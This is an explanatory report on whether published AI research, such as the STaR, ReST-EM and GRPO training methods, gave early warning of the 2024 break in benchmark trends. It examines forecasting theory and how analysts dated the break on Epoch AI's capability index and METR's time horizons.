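# Published research as an early signal of breaks in AI benchmark trends

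## What it means for research to signal a break

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so anyone can compare different AI models on the same test. Sorted by date, the scores show how fast AI has improved, and forecasters extend the trend to estimate what models will do next. Sometimes scores jump above the trend, as they did in 2024, when models that reason at length before answering appeared. Universities and AI companies publish many papers on new methods, some of them well before any product uses the method. The question is whether a careful reader of those papers could have predicted the jumps, and how far ahead.

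### Scores and the lines through them

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics, followed the usual course of a benchmark. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, answered about 44 percent of the questions correctly in 2020. By 2024, several models had passed 86 percent, close to the roughly 90 percent that human experts reach, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND. After that, the test could measure little further progress, and researchers turned to harder ones.

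The frontier score is the best score any released AI model has reached on a benchmark by a given date. It never falls, and it rises in steps because companies release models one at a time. It leaves out anything a company has built but not released, so a laboratory may have had a method working for a year before the frontier score moves.

A trend fit is a curve that a forecaster fits to past frontier scores and extends forward, using no information about methods. For example, METR, a research group that tests AI agents, scores models by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a set success rate, usually 50 percent. Sarma and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. If the horizon today is H, the fit forecasts a horizon of H × 2^(t/7) after t months. For a model that can complete one-hour tasks today,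 that means eight hours after 21 months and a forty-hour working week after a little more than three years.

Extrapolating a trend looks crude, but it has a good record. James Bright, a business-school professor who helped to found technology forecasting as a field, defended it in a chapter of Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues' *Technological Innovation* (1975). Bright argued that technical progress results from a compromise among physics, money, skills, rival products and users' reactions, and that these many offsetting forces tend to smooth it. Anyone who expects the trend to bend should therefore name the force that will bend it, when it will do so, and by how much. Bright trusted such extrapolations for five or ten years, occasionally twenty.

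The weakness of extrapolation is that its only inputs are dates and scores. Suppose a laboratory publishes a powerful new training method in May, but no released model uses it before July. A forecaster who fits a curve in June gets the same curve as if the laboratory had published nothing, because the method has not yet changed any scores. Sarma and colleagues note this limit, writing that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

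Past scores rose partly because researchers kept finding better methods and companies kept adopting them, so a trend fitted to those scores already includes the gains from the usual supply of new ideas. Bright's chapter in Kelly and colleagues describes the same pattern in older technologies. Each one improves slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears some limit, and by then a successor has often taken over. A single smooth curve drawn across the tops of these S-shaped curves can continue unchanged through several replacements. A trend break is a lasting change in the level or slope of frontier scores that the earlier fit does not predict. A new method produces one only if it adds more than new methods usually add, or adds it sooner. Many good papers will never do that and will only help sustain the existing trend.

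### Where a better score comes from

Developers build a language model in stages, and a new method can apply to any of them. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Post-training then makes the model useful, for example by teaching it to follow instructions or solve problems. Much of post-training relies on reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, receives a reward for good ones, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned the reward.

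Chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Test-time compute is the computation used when a model answers a question, rather than during training. A longer chain of thought uses more test-time compute, and so does making fifty attempts at a problem and keeping the best.

Forecasters have had far better data on some sources of AI progress than on others. The computation used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues, and "scaling laws" relate that growth to a model's error rate in predicting text with surprising regularity. Those laws don't cover gains from letting a trained model reason for longer, so a forecaster with exactly the right training figures could still have missed them.

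### Leading indicators and weak signals

Economists have long faced a similar problem, because they want to detect a recession before it shows in the output figures. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, publishes composite leading indicators, which are indexes meant to turn before the economy as a whole does. It aims for a lead of six to nine months, though the actual lead varies. The indexes signal a turn but give little idea of its size.

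The OECD judges a leading indicator by the length and consistency of its lead, how closely it follows the cycle, and whether it shows missing or extra cycles. Applied to research papers, these criteria mean that the signal must come before the break, do so regularly, and seldom be wrong. A missing cycle corresponds to a break that no paper signaled, and an extra cycle to a paper that signaled a break that never came.

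Bright applied this way of thinking to technology, notably in a 1970 *Harvard Business Review* article, "Evaluating Signals of Technological Change". His argument depends on innovations developing slowly. In his chapter for Kelly and colleagues, an innovation moves from scientific understanding to a laboratory demonstration, then to a full-scale prototype or field trial, and then to first operational use, over years or decades and mostly in public view. A forecaster can therefore "monitor" it by searching for possible forerunners of a large change, working out what would follow if they are genuine, choosing what to measure to check them, and reporting in time for somebody to act. Half a century later, Sarma and colleagues recommend much the same for AI, suggesting that forecasters track several leading indicators at once and update them quickly.

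Bright's stages fit AI research rather well. A paper that shows a method working on a small model is a laboratory demonstration. The frontier score moves at first operational use, when a company releases a model that uses the method. The time scale fits less well. The sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, whose figures Bright cites, found a median of 33 years from conception to commercial success for 19 inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913. That history doesn't guarantee a useful warning in AI, where the best model may hold its place for only a few weeks.

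Bright acknowledged that two series can move together for years and then diverge because different forces were driving them. He also acknowledged that a forecaster can be overwhelmed by collecting and sorting the many apparent signals. The only remedy Kelly and colleagues report for this is to wait for the true signals to emerge eventually, with luck while a little lead time remains. This doesn't help much if a paper's meaning becomes clear only when the scores start to rise, because the paper then gives no earlier warning than the scores.

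Igor Ansoff, a theorist of corporate strategy, studied the same problem in companies. *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (Ansoff, 1975) points out that most of the companies caught unprepared by the oil crisis of the 1970s already had modern forecasting and planning systems, so a lack of such systems could not explain the surprise. According to the summary of Ansoff's position in *Technological Monitoring Radar* (Ozaki, Del Rey and Almeida, 2011), planners need information that is early enough to act on and definite enough to show what to do. Early information is usually vague. Ansoff called it a weak signal, an indication of a threat or an opportunity that does not yet have a clear shape. A paper reporting that a small model improved on one set of school mathematics problems would be a fair example, since it is public early but nearly useless for predicting what the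 best model will score in two years.

The term has since spread, and its meaning has loosened. *Revisiting Ansoff's weak signals*, a literature review, finds various definitions in use and calls for more clarity. In *What We Do*, the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a forecasting organization, says a signal can be anything that catches attention in one place and points to something larger, such as an event, a local trend or an organization. That definition may help people who want to widen their imagination, but it is too broad for a test, because something of the sort will have preceded almost any break.

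Narrower definitions are therefore needed:

- A **signal** is a public paper or report, dated before a break, that shows the method later credited with the break.
- The **lag** is the time from the signal's publication to the break in frontier scores.
- A **false alarm** is a published method that looked like a signal and had no break after it.

Because a signal must be "later credited", nobody can identify one on the day it appears. At that point a paper is only a candidate, which may turn out to be a signal or a false alarm. A study that counts only the signals therefore leaves out the evidence from false alarms.

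Unlike economic indicators, papers can also help cause the change they signal. In 1892 the physicist William Crookes wrote that wireless telegraphy was within reach of the research of the time. Guglielmo Marconi read the prediction as a student and, by Bright's account in Kelly and colleagues, was inspired by it to develop radio. This is some reason for optimism about papers as signals, since a company that adopts a published method directly links the paper to the benchmark score. The lag between them isn't fixed, because it depends on who reads the paper and how much they spend on it.

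### Three questions to ask of any break

Research counts as a signal only if a dated document shows the method working. A wish or a general prediction is not enough. Crookes's article, though influential, would not count because Crookes described a possibility without demonstrating it.

The usefulness of a research signal depends on both the typical lag before the break and how much that lag varies. A lag of two weeks leaves no time to change a forecast. If lags range from six months to ten years, the forecaster learns that something is coming but not when. Something similar happened to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. In 1950 he expected computers and automatic control to become widespread in factories within ten to twenty years, or sooner if there was a war, and unemployment to be worse than in the 1930s. Twenty-five years and two wars later, automatic factories were still not widespread,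 as Bright notes in Kelly and colleagues. Wiener had identified a real technology but was wrong about the date and the size of its effect.

**Did using the signal improve forecasts?** This is the hardest of the three questions, and answering yes to the other two does not settle it. It requires comparing a forecaster who used the research with a trend fit made on the same date for the same benchmark, and scoring both against what happened. A forecaster can know about a method without knowing what it will do. The scientists who advised the US Army Air Forces in 1945 knew about atomic power, but their chairman, Theodore von Kármán, wrongly forecast that it would drive aircraft before it ran power stations.

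Anyone who forecasts AI progress from published research also has to do better than a trend fit, which is particularly hard in computing. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reviewed one hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. Fewer than half of the forecasts proved good and timely, but in computers and communication about 80 percent did. Albright attributes this to sustained trends in the underlying technology, which made those fields easier to forecast.

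Expertise may not be enough to recognise a signal. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warned that specialists can miss solutions from neighbouring fields, and that their narrow knowledge can spoil a forecast made only by experts. It called for a blend of experts and crowds. Bright, who studied dozens of failed forecasts between 1969 and 1971, found that some forecasters had missed technology that was plainly on its way because they had not searched the early stages of innovation. Others had been unwilling to follow an exponential trend already in the data. Bright thought the sample far too small to settle anything and, in Kelly and colleagues, recommended historical studies of how people could have identified signals at the time.

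### Ancestors are easy to find afterwards

Such studies can mislead because they are done in hindsight. Joseph Martino, a US Air Force officer who wrote on forecasting, held that precursor events foreshadow many breakthroughs long in advance, and gave atomic power as an example. His sequence starts with Einstein's 1905 paper on mass and energy and runs through a long series of public events to the chain reaction of 1942. The links are real, but Martino knew the outcome before he looked for its precursors, and a search of that kind will always find some, because every technology builds on earlier work. A physicist in 1905 could not have told which of the new papers would lead to a reactor. Even just before the Second World War, when most of the sequence was in print, the US National Research Council's forecasts missed atomic energy, along with radar, jet propulsion and antibiotics. Both Martino's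 example and the missed forecasts are in Bright's chapter in Kelly and colleagues.

Research can look like a much better signal in hindsight than it was at the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 papers in one year look equally promising and that four of them lead to a single later break. A historian who starts from the break finds that all four papers behind it were published beforehand. But a reader who had raised the alarm at each of the 200 papers would have been right four times, or 2 percent of the time. To do better, a forecaster has to find some feature, visible at the time, that separates the four from the rest.

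Avoiding hindsight requires choosing candidates by a rule that uses only what people could have known at the time, then following all of them, including those that came to nothing. A US government committee took the first step in 1937, when it listed inventions likely to have large social effects. The list included television, air conditioning, plastics and synthetic rubber, but also gasoline from coal, "steep-flight aircraft" and tray agriculture.

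## Deciding whether and when a trend broke

Measuring how far ahead of a trend break a paper appeared requires a date for the break. Dating a break takes five steps: choosing a metric, building a series of frontier scores, fitting rival curves, comparing their predictions with later data, and putting an interval around the date. The date of the 2024 break is still disputed. Estimates range from April to October, a period that includes OpenAI's release of the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024. Reasoning models are trained mainly by reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering.

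### Two measures that span the break

A single test such as MMLU wears out too soon to serve here, so most analysts use one of two longer-lasting measures.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a composite score from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Few models have taken every benchmark, but many benchmarks have some models in common, and comparing those models' scores shows which benchmark is harder. The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is σ(a(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The method estimates all these numbers together, so a 2023 model and a 2026 model can share a scale without having taken the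 same tests.

The index drew on 41 benchmarks by mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, which requires at least four results for each model. Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, so only differences and changes of slope are meaningful. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the METR time horizon.

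To measure an AI agent's time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes fitting a logistic curve, σ(b(ln H − ln t)), that gives the agent's chance of success on a task with human time t. The horizon is H, the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Because the horizon grows by doubling, analysts plot its logarithm, which turns a constant doubling time into a straight line.

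The slope of that line is more reliable than any point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, although counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. An error that affects all models alike shifts the whole line without moving its bends. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out because METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

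### Eight curves and a test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) applied the procedure to four metrics: ECI, the logarithm of the METR horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI built the series of frontier scores for each metric in four ways. One kept only models that beat every earlier release. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two turned the records into daily values, either by carrying the best score forward until the next record or by drawing a straight line between records. The daily versions help avoid mistaking more frequent releases for faster progress, which can happen when a series has one point per release.

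Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each series, where y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Form | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two independent lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or one with a single breakpoint | The pace changes at most once |
| Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | The pace rises very slowly |
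| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | The pace itself grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at date t₀ |

A curve with more parameters will nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. Its method, expanding-window cross-validation, starts with the early part of a series, which for ECI was the data up to June 2024. The analyst fits a curve to those points, predicts the scores for the next six months, and records the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared prediction error. The analyst then adds one observation to the window and repeats these steps until the data run out. Epoch AI also checked how much each ranking depended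 on a few points by dropping single observations, or a tenth of the daily values at a time, and seeing whether a different curve ranked first.

There was strong evidence that progress had sped up on ECI, the METR horizon and the mathematics index. Separating reasoning models from the others worked best across the three metrics. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On each metric alone, however, several upward-bending curves also did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a growth rate. This matters for dating a break because quadratic and exponential curves accelerate continuously and have no break date.

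Separating reasoning models from other models also depends on hindsight, since nobody in early 2024 could have drawn a separate trend line for a kind of model that no company had released. The "reasoning" label also combines several changes, because in the same few months companies were using more computation to produce answers and relying more heavily on reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI did not try to separate these.

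WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggested this might be because the test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

The three metrics that sped up mostly measure programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The break was therefore found in tasks with checkable answers, and we would need evidence from other kinds of tasks to extend the finding to AI capability in general.

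### April, September or October

The April date comes from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI, which covered 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Seventeen of them set an ECI record. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a hinge:

y = a + bt + d × max(0, t − c)

Epoch AI fitted a trend line whose slope changes once. It tried 5,000 dates for the change and kept the one that gave the smallest total squared error, which was 8 April 2024. The frontier gained 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

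Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so the comparison has to penalize the extra parameters. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) does this. It is n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n, where n is the number of points, k the number of parameters and RSS the sum of squared errors, and a lower value is better. The single line scored 50.4 and the hinged pair of lines 47.0, a moderate preference for a break. When Epoch AI randomly resampled the 17 points 2,000 times, the hinged pair had the lower BIC about 80 percent of the time. Epoch AI did not compare the hinged pair with a smooth exponential.

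Ninety percent of the resampled estimates of the break date lay between 17 March 2023 and 19 August 2024, a span of 17 months. The speed-up could have been anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

For the METR horizon, Epoch AI put the break in October 2024, with growth about 40 percent faster afterwards. In a third analysis, which used index values from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI drew one line through the record-setting reasoning models, starting with o1-mini, and another through the record-setting non-reasoning models, without estimating a break date. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6.

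| Metric | Method | Date of break | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Two joined lines | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 to 15.5 points a year |
| ECI | Split by type of model | 12 September 2024, by assumption | 6 against 14 points a year |
| METR horizon | Epoch AI's breakpoint | October 2024 | About 40 percent faster |
| METR horizon | LessWrong resampling | Late April 2024 (median) | Not part of the resampling |
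| WeirdML V2 | Eight curves compared | No break found | None |

### Did the slope change before o1?

The resampling in the table comes from a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum, who fitted two joined lines to the record-setting METR horizons. To see whether the result depended on a few models, the contributor deleted a random fifth of the points, refitted the lines, and repeated this thousands of times. The median break date was 2024.31, or late April 2024. The middle half of the estimates ran from 2024.14 to 2024.35, roughly late February to early May. The 5th percentile was 2023.00 and the 95th was 2024.36. This spread reflects how much the date depends on individual models, but it is not a full confidence interval, because every trial reused most of the same few points and none accounted for the error in each measured horizon.

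The result conflicts with the usual explanation, that models with built-in chains of thought caused the faster growth. If growth sped up in the spring, models that appeared in September cannot have started it, and several models without built-in chains of thought were already on the faster trend line. The contributor considered two other causes, training on human feedback and a secret technique. But training on human feedback had reached released models in 2022, too early to explain the change, and a secret technique that important would probably have leaked. The contributor still preferred chain of thought as an explanation, though an imperfect one.

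One reader with long experience of such regressions warned that the position of a hinge is unreliable, especially when the two slopes are similar. Another thought the chart was consistent with a break as late as mid-2024. A third suggested dividing the data by type of model instead of by date, and when the contributor did so, the two lines looked like good evidence for chain of thought. Others proposed that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had improved models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet before any company released a model that wrote long chains of thought.

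The spring date is also doubtful because a hinged fit joins its two lines and cannot represent a jump, so it tends to put the break too early when the data contain one. If scores jump by J points and the slope rises from s₁ to s₂, the later line, extended backwards, meets the earlier one J/(s₂ − s₁) years before the jump. On Epoch AI's figures for 12 September 2024, the reasoning line stood at 137.3 and the other at about 132.6. Dividing the 4.7-point gap by the difference in slope, about 8 points a year, gives roughly seven months, so the lines cross in February 2024, when no reasoning model was available.

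This does not fully answer the objection, because the older kind of model sped up as well. In Epoch AI's revised values, the top score among these models rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The line of 6 points a year averages a nearly flat year and a fast one. The flat year is weak evidence of a slow trend, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points either way and GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that rivals needed a year to catch up. But the later rise is hard to attribute to o1.

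The METR figures that Epoch AI used show the same thing. The longest horizon in November 2023 was 8.6 minutes, with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised it to 18.7 minutes in June 2024. The first reasoning model, o1-preview, added less than four minutes, and a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtook it in October with 29.6 minutes.

Some of this rise may come from the way METR measures difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In that analysis, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Frontier models crossed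 this easier range between early 2023 and late 2024, so the horizon could have risen quickly in those months without any unusual gain in ability. The effect doesn't apply beyond 30 minutes, yet the horizon reached 91 minutes with OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 that November. If Fithian is right, the stronger evidence of a real acceleration dates from the reasoning models.

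An essay on measurement, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, raises a further doubt. Researchers write new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, so the 2024 acceleration in both ECI and the METR horizon might come from a shared flaw in the measures. Nobody has yet shown, though, that such a flaw would produce a bend in 2024 in particular. The evidence for an acceleration is fairly strong, but these data can place it only roughly between spring and autumn 2024, so any lag measured to the break is uncertain by the same half-year.

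### Choices that move the date

The choice of metric matters most, since it can decide whether there is a break at all. Even with one metric, the way the data are summarized can affect the date of the break. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave the METR doubling time as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By these figures, growth was about 14 percent faster than the historical rate in 2024 and 56 percent faster in 2025, so an analyst looking for the largest change between calendar years would date the break to 2025.

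The next choice is which models to include. Epoch AI's main conclusions held in all four versions of its series, so the acceleration does not depend on using record-setters instead of named releases. But all four versions pool several companies, and one company can set most of the records. In a November 2026 addition to the ongoing thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) separated the companies and found that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's best ECI score kept rising at its old pace through 2024 and began rising about twice as fast only in late 2025. So what looks like a single break in the frontier may be the date when one company adopted a method and pulled ahead, with others following a year later.

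Index values also change after publication. Epoch AI refits ECI whenever it adds results, which can change a model's score even if nobody has tested it again. Most of these changes are small, but one affects the evidence for the April date. In the data behind that estimate, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro set a record of 132.3 in May 2024, less than seven weeks after the estimated break. The later data separate two versions of the model. The May version scores 127.2, which is not a record, and the version released in late September scores 132.7. Correcting one point out of 17 will not overturn the result, but it removes an apparent jump from the months in dispute.

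A revision can also stretch the whole scale. METR replaced version 1.0 of its horizon with version 1.1, which has more tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared the two versions on seven systems that had scores in both. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of new scores against old was 1.206 (95 percent interval 1.021 to 1.390), so a doubling under the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold rise under the new one. Adding new values to the end of an old series would therefore create a false break.

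### Looking for another break in 2026

Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026 show no further upward break in the public index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set the latest record on 9 June with 162.5 points, which was almost exactly on the reasoning line. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5 and no model had beaten the June record, but that record was still inside the 90 percent prediction interval.

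METR was in a worse position to detect a break. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks, and it had not yet measured several new models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities continued along an exponential path, which is a straight line on the logarithmic scale, with no new bend. The models did worse where success takes judgment. They designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, which fits Epoch AI's caution about tasks that are hard to check.

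The strongest claim of a new break concerns only Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used AECI, the company's internal version of the index, which includes unreleased models. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought that AI's contribution to research might explain about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it lacked decisive evidence. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

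The disagreement over AECI, like the one over 2024, is about whether the trend jumped, changed slope, or both. By Anthropic's figures, Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months of progress at the old pace, while the later Claude Opus 4.7 was 1.0 points above it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace afterwards, but argued that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted both a jump and a change of slope, and found that the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, which is less than METR's figure.

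Analysts also disagree about the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that automation now drives most of the faster progress. nostalgebraist notes that each company's pace has doubled only once, and asks why Anthropic's doubling should not be the same speed-up that OpenAI had in 2024, arriving a year later.

A similar dispute followed a METR report of 24 November, which showed a kink in OpenAI's pretraining loss around March 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated gains at once. Pretraining loss is not a benchmark score, so this kink would count as a trend break only if ECI or the METR horizon also bent.

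## Models trained on their own correct solutions

Most analysts credit the 2024 break to reasoning models, so the search for an early signal starts with research on teaching models to reason. Developers can train a model on worked solutions written by people, but these are expensive and cover only problems the writers could solve. From 2022, several research groups instead had the model attempt problems with known answers, then trained it on its own attempts that reached the right answer.

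### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced the Self-Taught Reasoner in March 2022. It needs a pretrained language model, a large set of questions with answers but no working, and about ten worked examples. The method is a loop:

1. Show the model the worked examples and a new question. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. If the answer is right, keep the chain of thought.
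3. If it is wrong, add the correct answer to the question as a hint and let the model try again. If the new chain of thought reaches that answer, keep it but delete the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original model, which means training it further, on everything kept so far in this round.
5. Start again with the new model, and stop when scores stop rising.

One question in the paper is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The options are mouth, grocery cart, supermarket, fruit basket and fruit market. Suppose the model reasons that grapes are fruit and answers "fruit basket". The program discards that attempt and prompts the model again with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The model can now reason backwards that the answer should be somewhere that holds groceries before payment, and that a cart fits best. The program adds this explanation to the training data without the hint, as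 if the model had found the answer unaided. Without hints, a problem that the model always fails would add nothing to the training data, and the loop would stall once the model stopped solving new problems.

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). They tested it on CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps.

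| Model and training | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, worked examples in the prompt only | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| GPT-J, STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-J, STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on answers without reasoning | 73.0 | Not reported |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR raised GPT-J's performance to that of a model about 30 times its size. When adding two numbers of up to five digits, GPT-J reached 89.5 percent accuracy after 16 rounds of STaR, compared with 76.3 percent for a version trained on sums without the intermediate steps.

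A reader of the STaR paper in March 2022 could have inferred that a model can improve by training on its own reasoning, given little more than the correct final answers. The paper gave much less reason to expect a jump in the best models' scores. STaR scored only 10.7 percent on GSM8K, though this was nearly double the score from ordinary fine-tuning. Google's far larger Minerva model reached 58.8 percent later that year without STaR, according to *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Zelikman and colleagues expected STaR to do better with a stronger starting model, but they did not try one.

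The starting model can be too weak for STaR. GPT-2, an older, smaller model, could not get the loop going even on arithmetic, because the loop needs some right answers to begin with. A right answer can also follow from bad reasoning, especially on a five-choice test, where guessing succeeds a fifth of the time. Sampling more varied attempts made this worse, and on arithmetic the written steps degenerated into nonsense. Researchers still use STaR as a baseline, and *EpiCaR* (2026) notes another problem, that training only on accuracy often leaves a model's confidence a poor guide to whether it is right.

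### ReST-EM and larger models

In December 2023, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues tested whether the loop would still help a model that was already good. In *Beyond Human Data*, they applied a simplified version, ReST-EM, to Google's PaLM 2 models. They sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, where STaR had taken one, and kept at most ten correct ones per problem. They dropped the hints, which in early trials had produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning.

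The tests were also harder. MATH consists of competition problems, and APPS asks for short programs, which a computer can check by running them. ReST-EM raised MATH accuracy by 5.94 points on the small PaLM 2-S and 6.34 on the large PaLM 2-L. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 points on another small version and 6.4 on PaLM 2-L. Earlier work had mostly used models of up to 7 billion parameters, and one study had found that the benefit shrank as models grew. Singh and colleagues found larger gains on the larger models, although two model sizes per test are weak evidence for a trend.

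The model's solutions were also better training material than human ones. Singh and colleagues trained one copy of the model on human solutions to about 5,000 questions, and another on model-written solutions to the same questions, using one solution per question each time. The second copy scored higher. This suggested that a shortage of human solutions need not limit training, as long as there were problems and a way to check solutions.

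On MATH, most of the gain came in the first round of the loop, and PaLM 2-L reached 41.9 percent in the third. On APPS, the second round made the model worse. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising throughout, so the model was probably overfitting, or learning the particular problems in its small training set. A reader in December 2023 could reasonably have concluded that the method worked on large models and added about six points. A reader who extrapolated the results to further rounds would have forecast little more improvement.

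### How filtering becomes reinforcement learning

STaR looks like a way of collecting data, but Zelikman and colleagues showed that it approximates reinforcement learning. Let x be a question, y its known answer, r the chain of thought that the model writes, and ŷ the answer it gives. The aim is to maximize the expected number of right answers:

J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y)]

Here 1(ŷ = y) equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, is

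∇J = Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x)]

The first factor is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second points towards parameters that make this chain of thought and answer more likely. Because the two are multiplied, discarding a wrong attempt has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero.

STaR still differs from full reinforcement learning in two ways. It collects a whole round of attempts before it retrains, so the later training steps use attempts from an outdated version of the model. It also learns nothing from a wrong attempt except through hints.

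Shao and colleagues, at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, dealt with both in February 2024. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same question from the current model, gives each a reward rᵢ, and computes an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries a problem four times and succeeds once, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every attempt earns the average reward and the model learns nothing, so only problems it solves some of the time are useful.

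GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalizes drift from a reference copy. The standard algorithm of the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of similar size to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory.

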